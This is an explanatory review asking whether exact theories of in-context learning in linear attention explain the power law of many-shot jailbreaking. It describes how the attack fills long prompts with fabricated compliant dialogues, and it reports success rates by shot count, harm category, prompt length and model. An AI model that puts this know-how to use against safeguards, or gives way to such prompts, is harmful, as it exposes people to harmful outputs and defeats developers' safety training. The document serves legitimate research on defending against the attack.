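# Do solvable theories of in-context learning explain the power law in many-shot jailbreaking?

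## In-context learning, power laws and what it would take to explain one

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt to a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). For example, a capable model given a few French words with their English translations, followed by another French word, will usually translate the last word. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability against a model's safety training. The attacker fills a long prompt with tens to hundreds of demonstrations of an assistant doing something that the developer trained the model to avoid. The more demonstrations there are, the more likely the model is to do the same, and a simple formula called a power law describes the increase. Mathematicians have worked out exactly how some very simple attention models learn linear regression from examples in their input. If both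 are cases of in-context learning, these exact results might explain the power law.

### Shots, defaults and long prompts

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made in-context learning widely known with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They tested it with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as its context window would hold (few-shot). A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples. Performance generally rose with the number of examples, and larger models gained more from them. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or recognises one it met in training. This question matters for jailbreaking because the training text probably already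 contains the unwanted behaviour.

A shot, then, is one demonstration, a question with its answer, and n is the number of shots in the prompt.

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Post-training then applies supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning that rewards preferred ones. This second stage gives the model its trained defaults, meaning what it does when the prompt contains no demonstrations. One such default is refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a model usually still refuses after a handful of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with such requests, but tends to answer after a very large number of them (the researchers tested up to 256).

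Nobody could have run that experiment on GPT-3. The longest prompts that Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested on harmful requests in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, about 34 times GPT-3's whole window. A typical window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and a little over a year later some held a million. Commercial models now accept prompts many times longer than those in the paper. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million tokens for every model in its latest range, and its *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* lists the full window at the standard price per token.

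### The formula and its constants

The obvious way to measure an attack is to count how often it works. For small n that count is often zero, and it stays zero while the odds behind it improve a great deal. Anil and colleagues therefore also tracked the negative log-likelihood, or NLL: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. An answer that is certain has an NLL of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.6. Lower means more likely. Over the prompts they tested, the average NLL of the unwanted answer followed

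NLL = C n^(−α) + K.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same pattern in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls as shots accumulate. When the floor K is zero, every doubling of n multiplies the NLL by 2^(−α), and a log-log plot of NLL against n is a straight line with slope −α. The intercept C sets the height of that line, so a higher C means the unwanted answer starts out less likely. K is the value the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows without limit, so when K is positive, the line curves and gradually flattens.

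The formula has no finite value at n = 0. With no floor, C is the NLL at one shot, though it is often loosely called the "zero-shot" level. Anil and colleagues also fitted a bounded power law, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which has the finite value C + K at zero shots. It stays nearly flat while n is well below the constant n_c and becomes an ordinary power law above it. It also has one more adjustable constant, which would help any formula fit.

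### What a power law in NLL does to the success rate

Take NLL = 10 n^(−0.5), with no floor. To get back to a probability, raise e to the power of minus the NLL.

| Shots | NLL | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The NLL column falls by the same factor for every fourfold increase in shots. The probability column starts near zero, climbs, and levels off towards one. Plotted against the logarithm of n, the probability forms an S-shaped curve that is steepest where the NLL equals 1. Someone who saw only success rates might think that the attack starts working at a few dozen shots, when the NLL has been falling steadily since the first. The phrase "power-law growth of success", used in discussions of the subject, is therefore loose, because it is the NLL that follows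 a power law.

The three constants matter to a defender in different ways. If training doubled the intercept in the example from 10 to 20, the answer would reach a probability of 0.37 at 400 shots instead of 100. That is an obstacle if the context window is short, but only a delay if it is long. With a smaller exponent of 0.25, doubling the intercept would multiply the required shots by 16. If the floor K were 3, the probability could never exceed 0.05, however long the prompt. If the exponent were zero, the demonstrations would have no effect.

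This conversion, e^(−NLL), is close to a success rate only for very short answers, such as a yes or no to a personality question. The NLL scores one exact wording, and a model can comply in many other wordings. Anil and colleagues add up the NLL over all the tokens of an answer, so for answers of about a paragraph the totals run into the hundreds and the implied probability is close to zero. Yet at 64 shots Claude 2.0, the model they studied most, complied with 37% of the requests in their deception category.

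The other caution is that the published curves average the NLL over many prompts, which differs from taking the NLL of the average probability. Suppose one prompt has a 0.9 chance of drawing the unwanted answer and another has a 0.0001 chance. The average probability is 0.45, but the average NLL is about 4.66, which converts to a probability of 0.009. A few prompts that rarely draw the unwanted answer can thus dominate the average NLL while hardly affecting the success rate. Averaging can even produce a power law that no single prompt obeys. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes such a case, where n counts repeated attempts instead of shots. Minus the log of the success rate falls exponentially for each problem, and the power law comes from pooling problems of very unequal difficulty. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues,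 2024) scores its fits on raw probabilities, so its fit errors do not measure the same thing as the errors of a fit to NLL.

### Regression as a test bed

Language is too messy for exact calculation, so theorists study a task they can fully control, called in-context linear regression. The examples are pairs of an input x and an output y, connected by a hidden rule. In one dimension, the rule is a single multiplier. From the pairs (2, 6) and (−1, −3), we can infer that the multiplier is 3, so the input 4 should give 12. In d dimensions, x is a list of d numbers, the multiplier becomes a list w of d regression weights, and y is the sum of the products of matching entries, perhaps with some noise. Each new context has its own w. The model is given n pairs and one more x, and must predict the missing y. Without noise, d pairs are generally enough to determine w exactly, and fewer leave part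 of it undetermined.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) showed that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can learn to do this. They trained a small one from scratch on such prompts, with d = 20 and no text. Its error was about 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero scores about 1. This is close to the error of least squares, the best possible method here. Memorizing weight vectors cannot explain the result, because using the best match among the 32 million used in training would still have left an error of about 0.2.

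Showing that a transformer can do regression does not give a formula for its error. Such a formula is hard to derive because of the attention step, in which each token gathers information from other tokens. The network computes a score for each pair of tokens. Softmax attention, the standard kind, exponentiates these scores and rescales them to sum to one, then uses them as weights in an average for each token. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights, so its output is a polynomial in the input, which makes it possible to compute exact averages over random data.

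Even this simplified version can do regression. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this ability to the product of each x and its y, averaged over the examples. This average approximates w, distorted only by the correlations among the entries of x and by the random sampling of examples. A matrix fixed in training can undo the correlations, and multiplying by the new x then gives the prediction.

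A solvable model is a simplified learning system whose error one can calculate with a formula instead of only simulating it. The formula usually holds exactly in a limit. Lu and colleagues let d go to infinity while the number of examples and the number of distinct training tasks grow in proportion to it, so the error depends on ratios such as n/d. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, study models with many layers. For suitably structured data, they derive an error that is a sum of power laws, with separate terms for training time, width, depth and context length. The context-length term looks very much like the many-shot formula. But it describes the squared error of a predicted number, whereas the many-shot formula describes the log-probability of a piece of text, and the exponent is not guaranteed to stay the same when one quantity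 is converted into the other.

### Two literatures

The researchers who measured many-shot jailbreaking and those who solved models of in-context regression have mostly worked separately. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless question-answering tasks and took this as some evidence that ordinary in-context learning drives the attack. They hoped that others would develop a predictive theory. Lu and colleagues' long review of earlier work on in-context learning doesn't mention jailbreaking. In 2024, Arora and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tried to derive the curve of performance against number of examples from a claim about the underlying learning algorithm.

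A few papers connect theories of in-context learning to many-shot jailbreaking. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) cites work on both. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that the mechanism of the attack "remains unexplained" and treats n harmful demonstrations as roughly equivalent to fine-tuning the model on those n samples. This idea comes directly from the linear-attention literature, but it does not yield an exponent. The paper's formula averages the updates over the demonstrations, so with a fixed step size the total shift need not grow with n. As late as June 2026, *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* described jailbreak research and mechanistic studies of in-context learning as looking at different things. No published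 paper appears to fit a curve from linear-attention theory to many-shot data.

### Five things an explanation should deliver

Many processes produce a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, so a theory can predict a curve like the many-shot one without explaining it. A satisfactory explanation would account for the following.

1. The shape of the curve, including where it stops being a power law. This is the easiest test to pass. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas (a power law, a bounded one, a logistic curve and one from Bayes' theorem) to small transformers that they had trained on artificial data, and the normalised errors all fell between 0.0268 and 0.0279.

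2. The value of the exponent, as a number that the theorist did not first read off the curve. A toy model in the appendix to *Many-shot Jailbreaking* does commit itself: it gives an exponent of 1 whatever the task.

3. What sets that value. There should be some property of the task, the training data or the network that an experimenter can change and then watch the exponent move as predicted. Otherwise a match on one dataset may be luck.

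4. How model size enters. Anil and colleagues found that larger models often have larger exponents. On two standard benchmarks, however, with an older family of models, they got a good fit from a formula in which size changes only the floor. A theory ought to say when to expect which.

5. What post-training changes. In the experiments of Anil and colleagues it raised the intercept and left the exponent roughly where it was, even when the training data included many-shot attacks. Regression theory starts at a disadvantage here, because its basic set-up contains nothing that corresponds to a refusal. A theorist has to add a trained default before asking how many examples it takes to override it.

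## Measurements of many-shot jailbreaking in language models

Most of the evidence on the shape of the many-shot curve comes from one paper. Anil and colleagues tested five models then in wide use: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. They ran only one of their tests, a set of yes/no questions about personality, on all five models, and the attack worked on every one. Nearly everything else in the paper concerns Claude 2.0 and smaller related models. The demonstrations came from a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm.

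### Three kinds of test

One set of tests used harmful requests, which call for answers of about a paragraph. Another used yes/no questions in which one answer expresses a trait such as psychopathy or narcissism. The last used 568 innocent questions, which the demonstrations answered with insults. Only the harmful requests involve refusal in the usual sense. On the other two tests, the model's trained default is an ordinary, decent answer, and it has to learn a specific alternative from the demonstrations.

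The researchers had Claude 2.0 itself classify the responses to harmful requests as refusals or potentially harmful answers. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Category | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots | 205 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.17 | 5.86 | 18.36 | 36.72 | 51.17 | 72.66 |
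| Discrimination | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.95 | 8.20 | 33.20 | 64.45 | 67.58 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 11.72 | 31.25 | 39.84 | 57.42 |
| Violent or hateful | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 13.67 | 28.91 | 39.06 |

Every entry is a multiple of 1/256, so each was presumably measured on 256 prompts, and 0.39% would be a single success. The first three columns therefore cannot show whether the attack improves between one shot and eight. For success rates near 50%, the sampling error is about three percentage points.

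On the other two tests, unwanted responses became common with fewer shots. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models almost always gave the unwanted answer by around 128 shots.

A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best attack HarmBench's creators had tried on the same model reached 2%. This is a useful check on the success rates, but it did not retest the power law.

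### What the NLL scores

For the curves, Anil and colleagues defined

NLL = E[−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)],

where the q's and a's are the demonstrated questions and answers, q\* is the final question, and a\* is one particular unwanted answer to it. E means the average over many random choices of all of these. In most experiments the final pair came from the same pool as the demonstrations. The method is economical, because a model that reads a long prompt assigns a probability to every answer along the way. The tenth answer has nine demonstrations in front of it, the fiftieth has forty-nine, and a single pass yields a whole curve.

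For a yes/no question the answer is a single short word, and its NLL falls from about 10 to below 0.01. For a harmful request, with the NLL summed over a whole paragraph, the published plots show values between roughly 400 and 560. Such a sum splits into two parts:

NLL(answer) = NLL(opening words) + NLL(the rest, given the opening).

The opening words of a response mostly determine whether it complies or refuses. In the deception row above, minus the log of the success rate falls by 4.5, from 5.5 at one shot to 1.0 at 64. The NLL of the full text appears to fall by tens over the same range. Averaging over prompts of unequal difficulty could account for part of the gap, but much of the fall in NLL probably comes from the second part. As the demonstrations accumulate, the model gets better at predicting the length, use of lists and tone of the helpful-only model's answers, which is not a loss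 of safety training.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that the NLL of harmful answers in Llama 3.1 8B fell steadily as they added shots, while the attack's success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. They therefore dropped NLL as a measure. The narrower lesson for theorists is that an NLL curve for free text measures how well a model predicts certain paragraphs, and that any link to compliance has to be shown separately.

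### Apparent exponents

Anil and colleagues do not tabulate their fitted constants, and they released neither data nor code. Readers can only estimate the exponents roughly, from the axes of the plots and the success rates, assuming a floor of zero.

| Quantity that falls | Shots | Size of the fall | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL of a paragraph-long harmful answer | 1 to 64 | at most 560 to 400 | at most 0.08 |
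| NLL of a yes/no answer | about 1 to 128 | 10 to below 0.01 | about 1.4 |
| Minus the log of the success rate, deception | 32 to 205 | 1.70 to 0.32 | 0.9 |

The yes/no figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7, depending on where the curve starts and ends. In the last row, the other three categories have values of 0.67 (violent or hateful content), 0.73 (illegal goods) and 1.0 (discrimination). So the same attack on the same model has an exponent near 0.08 if one scores a fixed paragraph, but near 0.9 if one counts harmful answers. Anyone who derives an exponent from a theory has to state which of the two it predicts.

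The exponent also depends heavily on the floor. Even a fully compliant model could not predict a paragraph word for word, so the NLL of free text must level off well above zero. The steepest fall consistent with the plots is from 560 at one shot to 400 at 64 shots, which gives an exponent of 0.08 with no floor and 0.35 with a floor of 350.

Such a small fall is also a weak test of the power law. A curve with exponent 0.08 passes through 473 at 8 shots, while one in which the NLL drops by a constant amount with each doubling passes through 480, a difference of 1.4%. The yes/no data provide a much better test because they cover three orders of magnitude, but even those plots are straight only after enough shots.

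*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, the main replication, has the same difficulty. It divides each answer's NLL by the number of tokens, which changes the height of the curve but should leave the exponent about the same. With up to 48 insulting demonstrations, the curve for Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of −0.013 ± 0.001 on logarithmic axes. The exponent is below 0.05 whatever the bases of the logarithms. Behaviour can still change a lot when the curve is this shallow. On one of the paper's sets of harmful questions, the model answered appropriately 94% of the time after 4 shots but was highly susceptible after 48.

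### What changes the curve

Anil and colleagues varied the task, the model and the prompt, and found several regularities that a theory ought to reproduce.

**Harmless tasks.** Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six harmless question-answering benchmarks: LogiQA, TruthfulQA, Winogrande, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and CREAK. They ran these tasks on the pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0, before any post-training, so the results are not quite directly comparable with those for jailbreaking. The results are some evidence that the power law predates safety training, and weaker evidence that one mechanism produces both sets of curves.

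The four categories of harmful request gave lines at different heights with similar slopes. This similarity is weak evidence that the categories share an exponent, because all the exponents are below about 0.08, and lines that shallow can look parallel even when their exponents differ by a third. The slopes from the success rates range from 0.67 to 1.0, which suggests that the categories do differ somewhat.

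**Model size.** The evidence that larger models have larger exponents comes from models in the Claude 2.0 family, all post-trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models also needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of the unwanted answer.

**Format.** The researchers changed the labels that mark who is speaking, for instance by translating or swapping them. On the insult test, this shifted the line without changing its slope much. They also found that the model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the usual ones within the first few exchanges. One would expect a one-time adjustment early in the prompt to change the intercept but not the exponent.

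The replication only partly supports the claim that format changes the intercept but not the slope. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* compared the standard labels with made-up ones, which an attacker would have to use if the host stripped the real labels from user input. On the insult data, which come from Anil and colleagues, the slope was −0.013 with both kinds of label. On all three sets of harmful questions, made-up labels flattened the slope significantly, so the claim may hold only for insults.

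**Topic.** When the final request concerned deception and every demonstration came from the discrimination category, the attack failed. When the demonstrations came from all the categories except deception, it worked about as well as with matching ones. For most categories, leaving the matching category out of the demonstrations in this way reduced success, though success still rose steadily with the number of shots. Apparently, a model infers something general, such as "this assistant complies", from varied examples but only something narrow from narrow ones. In regression theory, the natural counterpart to the variety of topics is the set of directions in input space that the examples cover. Examples that all lie along a few directions give no information about the regression weights in the others.

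The effect of post-training on the intercept and exponent is the most important of these regularities for safety. Later work conflicts with that of Anil and colleagues on this effect, and the conflict needs to be discussed separately.

### Two more elaborate formulas

A plain power law did not fit well at small n, so Anil and colleagues tried the bounded version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K. They tested it on the psychopathy questions with four models of different sizes from a family older than Claude 2.0. It fit the data closely even at few shots, though perhaps only because it has an extra constant.

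The bounded law also complicates the finding about model size. After subtracting the floor, the slope of its log-log plot at n shots is

−α n/(n + n_c),

which is half of α when n equals n_c and approaches α only when n is much larger. Suppose that two models both have α = 1, one with n_c = 5 and the other with n_c = 50. At 16 shots their slopes are 0.76 and 0.24. Someone who fitted plain power laws around that point would conclude that the first model has an exponent three times as large, when in fact it only starts learning sooner. The published size comparison uses plain power laws over a few dozen shots, so it could reflect a difference in α, in n_c, or in both. These are different claims about what scale does, and a theory might predict one without the other.

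For two benchmarks, the researchers went further and fitted all the model sizes with a single formula, the double scaling law:

NLL(n, N) = C_n(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N).

Here N is the number of parameters in the model. The first term depends only on the number of shots and the second only on N, so a bigger model has a lower floor but learns from examples at the same rate. The formula has six constants and fitted results on TruthfulQA with up to about 128 shots and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with up to about 16. The models had up to 52 billion parameters.

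A scaling law that adds a term for model size to a term for the number of demonstrations, n, failed on the psychopathy questions. Anil and colleagues offer no reason, but a possible one follows from the algebra. If the two terms add, the gap in negative log-likelihood (NLL) between a small model and a large one is the same at every n. That is possible on TruthfulQA, where the NLL stays at about 8 or more. On yes/no questions, enough demonstrations bring the NLL close to zero, so the gap has to shrink. Model size must then affect how fast the curves fall. If this is right, the disagreement about whether scale changes the exponent partly reflects a difference between tasks where the NLL stays high and tasks where it gets close to zero.

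### Shots or sheer length

Every extra demonstration also makes the prompt longer. If long prompts weaken refusals by themselves, part of the measured effect of adding shots comes from length, and a theory that attributes the whole effect to learning from examples would be wrong.

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples. They built prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens from harmful examples of three sizes, so that the longest prompts held 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. They tested versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 50 requests that models refused when asked directly. The attack's success depended mainly on the length of the prompt, and much less on how many examples it contained. Success often peaked early, declined as the prompt grew, and rose again near the limit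 of the context window.

The content of the examples seemed to matter little. Harmless question-and-answer pairs worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in Llama models. Meaningless filler text also worked about as well. Examples on varied topics had no consistent advantage over examples on a single topic, contrary to what Anil and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues suggest that the origin of the examples may explain this last difference, since theirs came largely from public datasets and those of Anil and colleagues were newly generated.

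Most of these tests began with an instruction telling the model to abandon its safeguards. With an ordinary instruction, the models largely resisted, though they complied somewhat more often near the maximum length. So the experiments may mostly show how long filler affects a model's resistance to an explicit jailbreak, rather than what it learns from demonstrations. If so, the results do not refute the idea that many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning, even though they appear to.

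One of the paper's own controls supports in-context learning as the explanation. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers, but harmless ones did not. After instruction tuning, the model was more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to harmless ones. Post-training therefore seems to be involved in any effect that prompt length has on refusals.

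The tests without refusals are better evidence that the demonstrations, and not just the length of the prompt, change the model's behaviour. Length alone might make a model stop refusing, but it is hard to see how it could make a model insult someone who asked about Cantonese opera, or choose the psychopathic answer with a probability above 99%. Anil and colleagues' topic experiment also suggests that the content of the demonstrations matters, since narrow and varied demonstrations had very different effects at the same number of shots.

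Studies that add length without harmful demonstrations find no uniform effect. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the prompts of AI agents with between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of random, irrelevant or related text. At the same length, some models refused more often and others less. With 100,000 tokens of padding, the agents' performance also fell by more than half on both harmless and harmful tasks. A long prompt can therefore lower the rate of completed harmful tasks by making the model incompetent. *LongSafety* (2025) took 200 cases with contexts of more than 8,000 words and cut them to various lengths. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew. For the other models, the text's relevance to the request seemed to matter more than its length.

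Llama 3.1 appears to be unusually sensitive to prompt length, and outside researchers have done much of their many-shot work on this family. A power law in the success rate of harmful requests on a Llama model would therefore be weak evidence about in-context learning. Curves for yes/no answers or insults are safer for testing theories, preferably with a control prompt of equal length and neutral content. No published study seems to have measured the exponent with such a control.

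### Newer models

The models in the founding paper are long out of date. The most recent many-shot success rates come from Chen and colleagues, who used HarmBench requests and a separate safety model as judge. With 32 shots and no added defence, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 10.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.5%. At 256 shots, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3 12.1%. Two small open models were much more vulnerable, with peaks of 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, though the paper's table and text give different shot counts for these peaks. According to the text, Llama peaked at 64 shots, so going up to 256 did not raise its rate further.

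These rates are not directly comparable with the 31% for Claude 2.0, because the judge, the demonstrations and the number of shots all differ. They suggest that larger commercial models had become harder to jailbreak with demonstrations alone. But context could still override training in GPT-4o, where an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation had a success rate of 46% on the same benchmark and 100% on another.

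*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found the same pattern when a simulated user kept pressing for harmful help over dozens of turns. The open models GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B refused at first but complied more often as the conversation went on. Gemma's rate of safe responses fell as low as 15%. The user's messages also changed, often becoming more indirect, so accumulated context may not be the only cause.

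FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leaderboard ranks safeguards as a whole and is not a many-shot test, so a system with a filter that blocks harmful output would score well even if the underlying model still had a steep many-shot curve.

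No developer appears to have published such a curve for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Outsiders often cannot measure one because they need the probability of each token, which many commercial services do not provide. The original study excluded Google's models for the same reason. The exponents available for comparison with theory therefore come from models from 2023 and small open models.

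## Exact results for one layer of linear attention

A single layer of linear attention is the smallest attention network that can learn regression from its context. Its prediction is a short formula, so we can calculate how its error falls as the number of examples grows. The error falls as a power law with an exponent of 1, and the calculation shows that a layer with fixed weights cannot produce any other exponent.

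### From attention to gradient descent

The context enters the network as a table with one column per example. Each column holds an input x_i with its output y_i underneath, and a last column holds the new input x with a 0 in place of the missing output. For each example, the layer computes a score and a value, multiplies them, and averages the products over the n examples. Scores and values can mix inputs and outputs in several ways, but Lu and colleagues work through the resulting terms and find that one does nearly all the useful work. In that term the score is x_i · Mx, where M is a matrix of trained weights, and the value is v y_i, where v is a trained number. The prediction is then

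ŷ = (1/n) Σ v y_i (x_i · Mx) = x · Γ (1/n) Σ y_i x_i,

where Γ is v times the transpose of M. Training affects the prediction only through Γ, a matrix with d rows and d columns. The prompt affects it only through the new input x and the average of the products y_i x_i.

Gradient descent can fit the regression weights w to the same n examples, starting at w = 0 and reducing half the average squared error, (1/2n) Σ (y_i − w · x_i)². The gradient at the starting point is −(1/n) Σ y_i x_i, so one step of size γ moves w to γ (1/n) Σ y_i x_i. Multiplying by x gives exactly the attention formula, with Γ equal to γ times the identity matrix. Any other Γ amounts to a step whose size depends on the direction. The attention layer produces the same output as the gradient step without any change to the network's own weights.

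Von Oswald, Akyürek and their colleagues discovered the connection in 2022 by constructing attention weights that carry out such a step. Groups led by Ahn and by Zhang then proved that a step of this kind is the best a single linear layer can do on the task, as Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) recount in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* Training might still have failed to find those weights, because the training problem is not convex and training could get stuck. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches a global minimum from a suitable random start.

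### What Γ stores

If there is no noise, the average of y_i x_i equals Sw, where S is the sample covariance, a matrix that describes how the entries of x vary together in this context. In a long context, S approaches the true covariance of the inputs, and a good Γ is close to the inverse of that covariance. In a short context, S is unreliable, and a good Γ is smaller. A layer trained on a wide range of tasks therefore stores in Γ the typical covariance of the inputs and how much weight to give a context of the length used in training, but nothing about any particular w.

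Wu and colleagues give the best Γ exactly. When the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and there is no noise, the best Γ is the identity matrix multiplied by n/(n + d + 1). The earlier one-dimensional example had the pairs (2, 6) and (−1, −3) and a hidden multiplier of 3. The average of y_i x_i is 7.5, which is 3 times the average squared input, 2.5. With n = 2 and d = 1, the best Γ is 0.5, so the layer estimates the multiplier as 3.75 and predicts 15 for the input 4, when the right answer is 12. Least squares would divide 7.5 by 2.5 and recover the multiplier exactly. The attention layer cannot do that division because training fixed Γ before this context arrived.

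Zhang and colleagues found that the layer tolerates several kinds of change between training and testing, but not a change in the distribution of the inputs, because of the same limitation. For example, if every input were twice as large as in training, S would be four times as large, and the predictions from a long context would be four times too big. The larger, nonlinear transformers in their experiments performed better under such changes.

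### The error with the best weights for each length

The next step is to calculate the error when the inputs are isotropic (equally spread in all directions, with variance 1) and there is no noise. By symmetry, the best Γ is then a single number γ times the identity matrix, and the layer estimates w as γSw. On a scale where always guessing zero scores 1, the average squared error for large d is

(1 − γ)² + γ² d/n.

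The first term is the cost of shrinking the estimate. A step size below 1 makes it too small even if S is perfect. The second term comes from chance correlations. In a finite sample, any two entries of x are slightly correlated by accident, with a variance of 1/n, so the estimate of each regression weight picks up a little of all the others. With d weights leaking into one another, the total is about d/n. (For Gaussian inputs it is exactly (d + 1)/n.)

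A larger γ reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives γ = n/(n + d), and substituting this back gives an error of

1/(1 + n/d).

The error is 0.5 when n = d, 0.25 when n = 3d, and 0.1 when n = 9d. For finite d, Wu and colleagues' theorem gives an error of (d + 1)/(n + d + 1), which is 0.512 when n and d are both 20. Lu and colleagues' more general formula reduces to the same law when training data and task diversity are unlimited.

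Bordelon and colleagues give (1 + n/d)^(−2) for this case, which would make the exponent 2. This appears to be a mistake, because their equation for the one-layer loss gives (1 + n/d)^(−1) when minimised over γ. The square matches a calculation in their appendix that measures a layer's error by the squared distance between Γ and the identity matrix. That squared distance is (1 − γ)², the error the layer would have if it were tested on unlimited examples, and it omits the sampling term. At n = 9d, the formula with exponent 1 gives 0.1 and the one with exponent 2 gives 0.01.

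The correct law has the same form as the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues fitted to many-shot data, with α = 1, n_c = d, C = 1 and K = 0. Neither literature seems to mention this match. The match means little on its own, partly because the law for linear attention describes squared error while the many-shot law describes NLL, and partly because the slow decline reflects a weakness of the layer. With 20 dimensions, the formula for one linear layer gives an error of 0.51 after 20 examples and 0.34 after 40, compared with about 0.02 and 0.0006 for Garg and colleagues' full transformer.

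With noisy outputs, an exponent of 1 in a language model would not point to linear attention in particular either. Let ρ be the noise variance when the signal variance is scaled to 1. Lu and colleagues show that even the best possible method, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), has an error of about ρ + ρd/n in long contexts. For the linear layer, their formula gives about ρ + (1 + ρ)d/n. Both errors approach the noise level at the rate 1/n, as expected of any reasonable method that estimates a fixed number of unknowns from noisy data.

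The linear layer needs (1 + ρ)/ρ times as many examples as ridge regression to get equally close to the noise level, so its disadvantage grows as the noise falls. The ratio is 2 when noise and signal are equally strong, but 101 when ρ is 0.01. Wu and colleagues conclude that the layer is nearly optimal when the test contexts are about as long as the training contexts. These ratios make that conclusion easiest to accept for noisy tasks.

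### The error with fixed weights

The law 1/(1 + n/d) assumes a different γ for every n, as do most published theory curves. Lu and colleagues train and test at the same context length, and Bordelon and colleagues choose the best step size for each length, so each point on their curves comes from a different network. A many-shot curve comes from one network with fixed weights, so the appropriate prediction keeps γ fixed and changes only n.

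Suppose the layer was trained on contexts with n = d, so that γ = 0.5. Because γ stays fixed after training, the error on a context of any length n is 0.25 + 0.25 d/n. The error is still 0.5 at n = d, but it never falls below 0.25, however many examples the prompt contains. The table compares this layer with one trained at n = 9d, for which γ = 0.9.

| n/d at test | Retrained for each length | Trained at n = d | Trained at n = 9d |
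|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A layer trained on long contexts does well on long prompts but badly on short ones, where it takes too large a step for the number of examples. With few enough examples, it does worse than always predicting zero. Wu and colleagues likewise warn that the layer may be suboptimal when the test length is very different from the training length.

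Fixing the weights also changes the form of the curve. The error becomes C/n + K, with C = γ²d and K = (1 − γ)², which is a plain power law with a floor. Retraining instead gives a bounded power law with no floor.

The exponent is still 1 when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. For a given task and new input, the prediction is an average of n terms, one per example. If the examples are independent draws, the mean of that average does not depend on n, and its variance is proportional to 1/n. The squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so it has the form K + C/n. This holds for every Γ, so training can change C and K but not the exponent. A different exponent requires retraining at each length, more layers, or a nonlinear network.

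No published paper seems to compare this result with the many-shot measurements. The exponent in this model cannot change. That is the only reason the result would fit Anil and colleagues' finding that post-training changes the intercept but leaves the exponent roughly the same. It also means the model cannot reproduce their finding that larger language models often have larger exponents.

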